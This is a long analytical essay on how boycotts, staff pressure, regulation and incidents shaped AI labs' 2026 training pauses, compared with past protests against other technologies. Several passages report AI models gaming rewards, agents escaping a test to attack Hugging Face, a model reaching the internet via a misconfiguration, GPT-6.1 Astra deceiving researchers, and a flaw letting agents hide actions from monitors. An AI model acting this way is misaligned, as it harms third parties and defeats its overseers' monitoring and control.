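A campaign called QuitGPT was already asking people to leave ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a pro-Trump committee. It grew very quickly after the Pentagon agreement, soon claiming 1.5 million participants and, a few days later, 2.5 million. These counts included people who had only signed up on its website or shared a message, so they don't measure cancellations.

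Outside measurements confirm a sharp reaction. The app analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. New downloads fell by 13%, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. These percentages don't measure how many people left or how many later came back. People can also delete the app but keep using the website, or keep paying for a subscription they have forgotten.

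On the day of the Pentagon agreement, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, about 50 million of them paying. If 2.5 million people had really left, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.3% of its users. If one in 18 of them had been paying $20 a month, the same proportion as among all users, OpenAI would have lost about $33 million a year. If all of them had been paying, it would have lost $600 million a year. The true figure was probably nearer the low end, because the count included people who had cancelled nothing. At the end of March OpenAI still reported more than 900 million weekly users, which rules out a mass departure, though the figure is too round to show the loss of a few million people.

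Leaving ChatGPT is much easier than leaving Facebook, because a chatbot works just as well if a user's friends use a different one. That helps explain why so many people could switch to Claude in a weekend. But most users either did not follow the dispute or did not mind. Even at the London march, held the day after the agreement, the protesters Transformer's reporter asked about it had not been following the news.

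OpenAI kept the contract but changed its terms. On 2 March Altman said the company had rushed the announcement and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause under which the military would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the system without a further change to the contract. Critics objected that "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance the military can call incidental. Outsiders cannot check how the Pentagon uses a classified system.

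After three days, OpenAI could not yet have known what the boycott would cost. Altman was probably responding to the publicity and to his own employees. Publicity also mattered most in King's study of earlier boycotts. Hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's two restrictions. OpenAI would probably not have reopened the contract so soon without the publicity and staff pressure, but nothing suggests that it considered giving up the work.

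### How users kept GPT-4o for six months

ChatGPT users had won a quicker reversal the year before. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, whose warm manner many people liked. Some users wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day Altman said paying users would get GPT-4o back, and it returned within a week.

OpenAI gave way easily because it had little to lose. It already had the model, and the people complaining were paying customers who wanted to buy more of its product. The reversal also went against what many safety campaigners wanted, because they thought GPT-4o was too sycophantic. Families later sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with the model had contributed to suicides.

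The users' success did not last. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Its admirers protested as they had in August, but OpenAI removed it on 13 February. By then the model had also become a legal risk, and OpenAI had newer models to offer.

### Staff pressure from Project Maven to the pacing letter

Staff have been better placed than customers to stop a lab from doing something, at least when the company could not easily replace them. In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it the following spring, and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI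 safety movement?* credits walkouts for the withdrawal, but the large Google walkout of 2018 took place in November, after the decision, and was about sexual harassment.

Google had no obvious commercial reason to leave Maven, so it probably left because of staff pressure. The contract was small, and the company was competing hard for AI researchers. Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir.

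Google's written pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, which employees won in 2018, lasted less than seven years. In April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 employees after protests over a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the pledge, arguing that democracies needed to lead in AI and that companies should help protect national security. That December its Gemini model became the first available on a new AI service for Pentagon staff. Employees had no way to enforce the pledge after the company's interests changed.

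In July 2026 staff at the labs signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for more coordination over how fast AI advances. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the signatories included many of its employees and some of its senior leaders. Because leaders signed too, the letter was not a revolt like the one over Maven. Anthropic backed the idea in the same post, saying the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing as soon as possible. Altman said in September that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

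The letter's request was easy for the companies to endorse, because coordination also depends on rivals and governments. The letter may still have made it easier for executives to speak publicly about slowing down. The resignation in September of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, may have had the same effect. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits Coxon with making safety concerns mainstream just before Amodei called for a slower pace.

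Staff can also influence a lab by choosing where to work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He claims that after a few such conversations the other companies almost always take more interest in those practices, but he offers no figures. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits.

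### What the labs paused in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several interruptions to their work in 2026. Most involved reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for completing them.

| Date (2026) | What stopped | Reason the company gave | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded three days of RL on one model | The model was learning to game its rewards | Training resumed from an earlier version |
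| April | Anthropic froze changes to its RL tasks | It was producing faulty tasks faster than it could check them | Lifted after about a month |
| July–August | OpenAI paused RL on models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run | Its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and its next model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks | RL resumed after two weeks, the largest run on 28 August |
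| July–August | Anthropic paused outside cyber tests and its riskier RL tasks | Its models had reached real computer systems without permission during tests | Mostly over by 31 August |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model had got limited internet access | Resumed after 11 days |
| Late September | OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its instructions | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

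Anthropic was changing its training before any of the summer's incidents. During the April freeze, it flagged more than a tenth of its RL tasks as faulty and reinstated them only after repairs. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described these transfers alongside the response to the summer's incidents, but Anthropic's account dates the effort to early April. Gizmodo reported that around then Anthropic also decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because it might enable cyberattacks.

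The pauses that attracted most attention began in July, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company used the two-week pause to harden its research systems and expand its monitoring. It also mentions early evidence that Astra, OpenAI's next model, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety rules. Anthropic disclosed its pauses on 31 August and became the second of the leading labs to say it had interrupted training over such incidents, according to Nolan (2026).

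On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and a more capable group of agents behaving as OpenAI's had could do catastrophic damage. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each lab, with access like an employee's. He also wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments to seek an understanding with countries such as China. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

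Amodei committed Anthropic to letting evaluators in immediately. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Musk thought that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new abilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

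Eight days after the essay, OpenAI had to stop training again, this time because a research model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The company used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, with internet access blocked. It announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the exercise found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

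During that second pause OpenAI also dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said more mildly that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. The company unveiled a replacement less than two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

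OpenAI's two pauses with known lengths together lasted about 25 days, and neither stopped the whole company. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued in August. The company launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in a week when its second pause was under way.

By late November OpenAI had ended every training pause it had announced. Anthropic had restarted its outside cyber tests and most of its RL by 31 August, but was still holding some high-risk tasks until staff had reviewed them or monitoring had improved.

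### Incidents, regulators or the public

The incidents best explain the timing and content of the summer pauses. Right after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let work resume case by case as each part met new security rules. The companies used the pauses to repair the kinds of weakness behind the incidents, and restarted training when they judged the repairs good enough. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

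This account relies heavily on the companies' own statements. They had an interest in presenting the pauses as responsible engineering, and outsiders don't know what else their executives discussed. But Anthropic's February rollback and April freeze also fit a technical explanation, because the company had no public scandal to respond to at the time.

Fear of regulation fits the timing less well. When OpenAI paused in July, the federal government was not threatening to limit training, and after Amodei's essay Trump rejected a slowdown. The FTC had begun its inquiry into the labs by then, but the public did not learn of it until September. Regulation may have had more effect on what the companies disclosed. California's law has required them to report serious safety incidents since January, and a company that expects an incident to become public has good reason to describe its response first.

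The offer of outside evaluators probably also came partly from a wish to influence future rules. Amodei wrote that laws take time and that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime. A lab that already has evaluators in its offices can ask Congress to write that arrangement into law. The White House accord, signed 17 days after his essay, proposed similar outside audits.

Public opinion is the weakest of the three explanations for the pauses themselves. By May, most Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, but the labs kept training. OpenAI resumed its most advanced training about a month before the midterm elections, although a company worried mainly about voters would have had reason to wait. It released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the elections, in which candidates of both parties had turned against the industry's data centres.

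Public hostility could still have mattered indirectly. An unpopular company has more to lose from a second incident, so it has more reason to pause for longer. OpenAI would have had to repair its systems anyway, but it might have done so more quietly if the public had distrusted it less. If public pressure changed anything, it was probably how openly the labs described the pauses, and perhaps how long they were willing to wait. It is hard to find a training run that they abandoned because of public pressure.

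### Whether talk of pacing is public relations

Critics suspected that the calls to slow down were good for business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that every proposal in his essay benefits Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the same tension at xAI, which had raised $20 billion to build more AI while Musk was agreeing that development should slow.

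Karpf's most specific objection concerns the evaluators' independence. The law requires banks to admit government supervisors, whereas Anthropic could withdraw its invitation to the evaluators. If they earn far less than the engineers they work beside, they will want jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn as much, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

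OpenAI's experience offers a partial answer. In October METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. That finding suggests the review was not designed as a public relations exercise. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, so the final judgement on the company's safety still rested with OpenAI itself.

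Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In November he said the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed a law that would require them at other labs and would set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei opposes broad pre-emption of state laws, which counts against the theory that he wants a mild national rule to replace stricter state ones.

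Anthropic says it must stay near the front to pull other companies towards safer practices, but its own progress also pushes them to go faster. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that the practices it promotes are still badly inadequate and don't justify speeding up the race. This criticism would apply even if Amodei were sincere and right that Anthropic's rivals need to slow down.

Because of the pauses, OpenAI lost research time and abandoned a model it had planned to sell, and Anthropic delayed new features for its customers. These setbacks are some evidence that the pauses were more than publicity. But the two companies kept competing. Days before Anthropic's planned stock market debut, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and advertised that it had beaten Anthropic's best model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

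## Whether the comparison with other industries holds for AI

Public pressure had little to do with the labs' pauses in 2026, but it did restrain some older industries, which campaigners who want to slow AI often cite as precedents. Sceptics answer that AI is too profitable, and too important to governments, for those precedents to be a guide. The comparison works well for data centres, which need land and permits much as reactors did, but it is much weaker for the AI models themselves.

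### Whether useful technologies always spread

The best-known argument that AI will spread despite opposition comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division. *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar, claims that almost every foundational technology has followed a "seemingly immutable law" by becoming cheaper and easier to use and then spreading everywhere. The argument rests mainly on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which are used across the economy and lead to further inventions. Some rulers refused such technologies for a while. The Ottoman Empire had no official printing press until 1727, and Japan's shoguns kept out most foreign technology for more than two centuries, but both eventually adopted what they had refused.

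Suleyman and Bhaskar expect AI to be especially hard to hold back, because competition between countries, enormous financial rewards and a culture of open research push it forward. They doubt moratoria are possible, since no government or company will want to give up such power alone. They also warn that societies that stop developing new technology tend to become unstable.

This argument is about where a technology ends up, and it allows for long delays on the way. Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review of Suleyman's book, point out that his own ten proposals include slowing AI development for a time, perhaps through export controls, and building popular movements in favour of containing it. They add that historians of technology would call the image of a wave simplistic. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*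 (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observe that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. For example, a government that believes nobody can slow AI is unlikely to try.

### Estimates of how much protest changed

In 2023 a researcher who had taken part in several AI protests published a reply to Suleyman. He accepted that powerful technologies may all spread in the end, but argued that even a short delay could matter a lot. He also thought electricity was the wrong comparison. Individual inventors developed many of the older general-purpose technologies, but a few very large companies build frontier AI, and the United States and China are competing for the lead. The reasons for resistance differ too. Groups such as PauseAI fear a catastrophe, while the Luddites smashed textile machines in the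 1810s to defend their jobs. In his view, a fair comparison needs a technology driven by similar forces and opposed for similar reasons.

He chose six fields that partly met this test. One was geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere). He then estimated how different particular outcomes would have been without protest, counting public advocacy as protest.

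| Outcome | Estimated influence of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stricter British emissions targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Ronald Reagan's move towards nuclear arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
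| First national bans on CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties after Reagan's move | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international limits on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

These ranges are personal judgements, not calculations from data, and he spent only a few hours reading about most of the cases. The GM figure is better supported, because he had spent 70 to 80 hours on that history and surveyed six historians. He first defined protest's influence as 100% minus the chance that the outcome would have happened without protest. He corrected this after a reader pointed out that an event can happen without having been certain. If protest raised the chance of a ban from 50% to 80%, its influence was 30 percentage points, but the first definition gives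 50.

Even if the ranges are right, they support weaker claims than they seem to. If protest added 10 percentage points to the chance of Germany's nuclear exit, the chance without it could still have been as high as 90%. The German figure also depends on what counts as protest, and should be higher for the whole movement since Wyhl, which helped create the Green party, than for the marches after Fukushima alone.

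The list includes only cases where somebody held back. It leaves out failed protests, such as those against the French reactor programme and GM food in America, so it cannot show how often protest works. Europe's moratorium closed a market, but Monsanto kept developing GM seed and selling it in the Americas. A pause in AI would have to stop development itself, so the figure of 30 to 50 points is not a reliable estimate of the likely effect of protests against AI.

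The ranking of the cases is more believable than the numbers attached to them. The researcher gave protest little credit for treaties and for decisions to give up nuclear weapons, and much more for stopping a university experiment. The Harvard team behind that experiment had planned a test flight in Sweden in 2021 that would have released no particles. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people, published a letter opposing it, and the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold about a month later. A university has less money at stake than a company and more reason to avoid a public quarrel.

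Social Change Lab has sought broader evidence on what protest achieves through literature reviews, polls and interviews with experts and policymakers. Its review of earlier research suggests that violent tactics succeed less often than non-violent ones. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss* describes polls in which support for climate policies did not fall despite such protests. People who knew about the protest group Just Stop Oil tended to be more supportive, but they may have cared more about the climate to begin with. In *Protest movements*, a discussion of the Lab's work, a critic objected that people surveyed before and after a protest may give the answers they think researchers want. The Lab replied that it had given its polling the lowest weight of all its evidence. Polls about climate protest in one country are also weak evidence about protest against AI.

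### The 2023 forecast for AI

The same researcher asked whether protest could bring about an American pause in AI development within about five years. He thought it would be difficult, mainly because the protesters had no political allies. Campaigners against GM crops could rely on Green parties in European governments, but in 2023 he could not identify any policymaker who clearly supported an AI pause.

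His diagnosis still fits, although opponents of data centres have since found many allies. By November 2026 several incoming governors had promised to pause new construction, and senators from both parties had called for a national moratorium. Representative Yassamin Ansari was one of very few politicians who had asked for a pause in developing advanced AI, and the president opposed a slowdown.

He also judged that AI companies were probably not lobbying on a larger scale than biotech companies once had, but warned that this could change, and it since has. American biotech companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, or about $23 million a year (roughly $45 million in today's prices). Leading the Future alone spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections, not counting the companies' ordinary lobbying. However, the biotech industry had no equivalent of Public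 First, which used money from Anthropic to support the other side.

His biggest mistake was to expect local political power to help AI's opponents less than it had helped Europe's GM campaigners. He reasoned that a company that disliked Californian rules could move its headquarters to Texas. He wrote about data centres mainly as possible targets for sabotage, which he advised against. Three years later, councils and voters across the country were refusing data centres, and the governor of Texas had ordered a halt to new permits. His forecast was more accurate for AI models, since no state has limited how companies train them.

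He thought trigger events, such as a strike by AI researchers or mass redundancies, would matter a great deal. Opposition to data centres grew without such an event, as developers announced more projects and electricity bills rose. The nearest thing to a trigger event came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack led OpenAI to pause some training, but by late November it had not led to a law limiting training.

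### Technologies that nobody pursued

Protest is only one reason why promising technologies go unused. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists dozens that governments or companies delayed, abandoned or never built. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study.

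Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they forget the weapons that states did not build. In hindsight, they tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. It is also just as easy to overestimate restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries alone may explain it. Many of his cases involve cost, infighting or chance, and he thinks moral concern, treaties or public pressure mattered in only a few.

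Restraint has been easier where a technology took a long time to develop, made no money along the way, belonged to a single institution or repelled the public. He also judged in 2022 that these features were absent or weak in AI. The public has since become much more hostile to AI, but the labs can now sell each new model to millions of customers.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for a narrower kind of case, in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) draws lessons from three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering might prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of climate damage a year for only $1 billion to $10 billion, yet scientists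 and activists have effectively prevented research into it. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

Part of the explanation is that regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, so they have good reason to refuse. American AI companies do not need official approval to release a model, so this reluctance does not protect the public from them. It does affect data centres, because council members who approve one can lose their seats.

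Limiting the use of a technology can also slow its development, because producers usually find cheaper methods as they make more. If each doubling of total output cuts the cost of a unit by 20%, the cost falls to about 33% of the original after five doublings, but only to 64% if opponents stop the industry after two. AI Impacts believes this happened to nuclear power from about 1970. Its claim that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive is too strong, since poor productivity and other problems account for much of the increase. The effect would probably be weaker for AI, because a lab can keep improving a model it uses only for its own research.

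The main doubt about these cases, as AI Impacts acknowledges, is whether companies would have received the gains. No company would have earned the trillions that geoengineering might save, and vaccine makers might have sold about as many doses a month later. AI companies can charge for what they build, so they have a much stronger incentive to continue.

### Rivalry with China

The most serious objection to the comparison is that an American government that stopped AI training could let China take the lead, whereas a European country that refused GM maize gave up little power to its rivals. Even politicians who believe AI is dangerous may therefore conclude that their own country should build it first.

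However, states have sometimes given up strategic technologies. Sweden was capable of building nuclear weapons by the late 1950s, but formally abandoned its programme in 1968. Kazakhstan inherited a large arsenal from the Soviet Union and had given it up by 1995. Kazakhstan's anti-nuclear movement had earlier forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for 1989. Protest may have helped in both countries, but Swedish leaders also doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone, and the United States gave Kazakhstan money and technical help.

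Reagan's change of position is a closer parallel, because the United States was competing to be the strongest nuclear power and those two countries were not. Millions of Americans had signed petitions for a nuclear freeze, and he went from suggesting that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters to saying he was with them. The cuts in weapons still required treaties with the Soviet Union. Protest in the United States could similarly push a president to negotiate with China over AI, but it could not make China agree.

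### Money and the benefits users feel

Some critics of the comparison argue that AI companies could perhaps spend tens of billions of dollars to protect themselves, which no earlier industry could have done. But industries with a great deal at stake have lost before. In 2010 Angela Merkel extended the lives of Germany's reactors, a decision worth about €73 billion in extra profit to German energy companies, and she reversed it the next year. Lobbying works best on issues few voters follow. AI is no longer one of those in the United States, although money can still help block a bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate.

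Unlike GM food, AI also has users who value it. A ban on chatbots would meet resistance that supermarkets never faced when they dropped GM soya. But a pause in training could leave existing models available, and users may not fight hard for improvements they have not yet seen. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in 2025, the users who protested wanted the old model back. Britain's generational tobacco ban has a similar advantage, since it takes nothing away from current smokers. Companies and investors would have more to lose from a pause than most users.

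### Where the work happens, and how fast

A company can sell AI where it has no buildings. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software that hides a user's location reportedly rose by 400%. Training the largest models is harder to move because it takes huge sites, scarce chips and a lot of electricity. AI Impacts expects the history of nuclear power to be a better guide if powerful AI requires large facilities and equipment that governments can easily track. But a data centre training a model may look much like one updating a search engine. Opponents can block a data centre without knowing what it will run, but enforcing a law that limits training would require inspectors who could find out.

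AI companies also have the advantage of speed. Even the European campaign against GM food, which was unusually quick, took almost three years from the first soybean shipments to the moratorium. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. A comment in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that AI pays off sooner than nuclear power did, because a company can train and release a system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. Politicians who restrict it would therefore give up near-term benefits.

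Governments can act quickly when someone has already done the political work. Merkel ordered reactors to shut within days of the Fukushima accident, but Germany had argued about nuclear power for decades and already had a law to phase it out. Such preparation may be the most useful thing a small AI protest group can do before a serious accident.

AI Impacts raises the harder problem that partial success may not be enough. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so stopping half of them removes about half of that danger. But a single very capable AI system might be able to cause a global catastrophe. Stopping half the systems is still well worth doing if the risk from each is low. If ten systems each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping five cuts the overall chance from about 40% to 23%. If each has a 50% chance, stopping five cuts it only from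 99.9% to about 97%.

### Companies that warn of the danger

Tobacco companies denied for decades that smoking caused cancer, and Monsanto presented GM crops as good for the world. Leaders of AI labs, by contrast, have spent years saying that their technology could be catastrophic, so opponents do not need a leaked document to show that the companies knew of the risk. Opponents also have sympathisers among the labs' staff, which GM campaigners lacked at Monsanto. These differences could make AI easier to restrain than the older industries.

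The warnings can also help the companies. A lab that explains the danger well can present itself as the right organisation to manage it, and can ask legislators to adopt rules it already follows. Some people dismiss the warnings as advertising and so take the risk less seriously. A government may respond by trying to move faster on AI. In 2023, advisers to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, warned that AI could soon kill many people, and he still wanted a dramatic increase in the country's AI capability.

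The researcher who estimated protest's influence advised AI campaigners to talk less about the probability of extinction and more about the injustice of a few executives taking that risk on everyone's behalf. GM campaigners had made Monsanto a villain in much the same way. Opponents of data centres have attracted far more support than PauseAI without relying on either argument, and they complain more often about environmental damage than about AI or AI companies.
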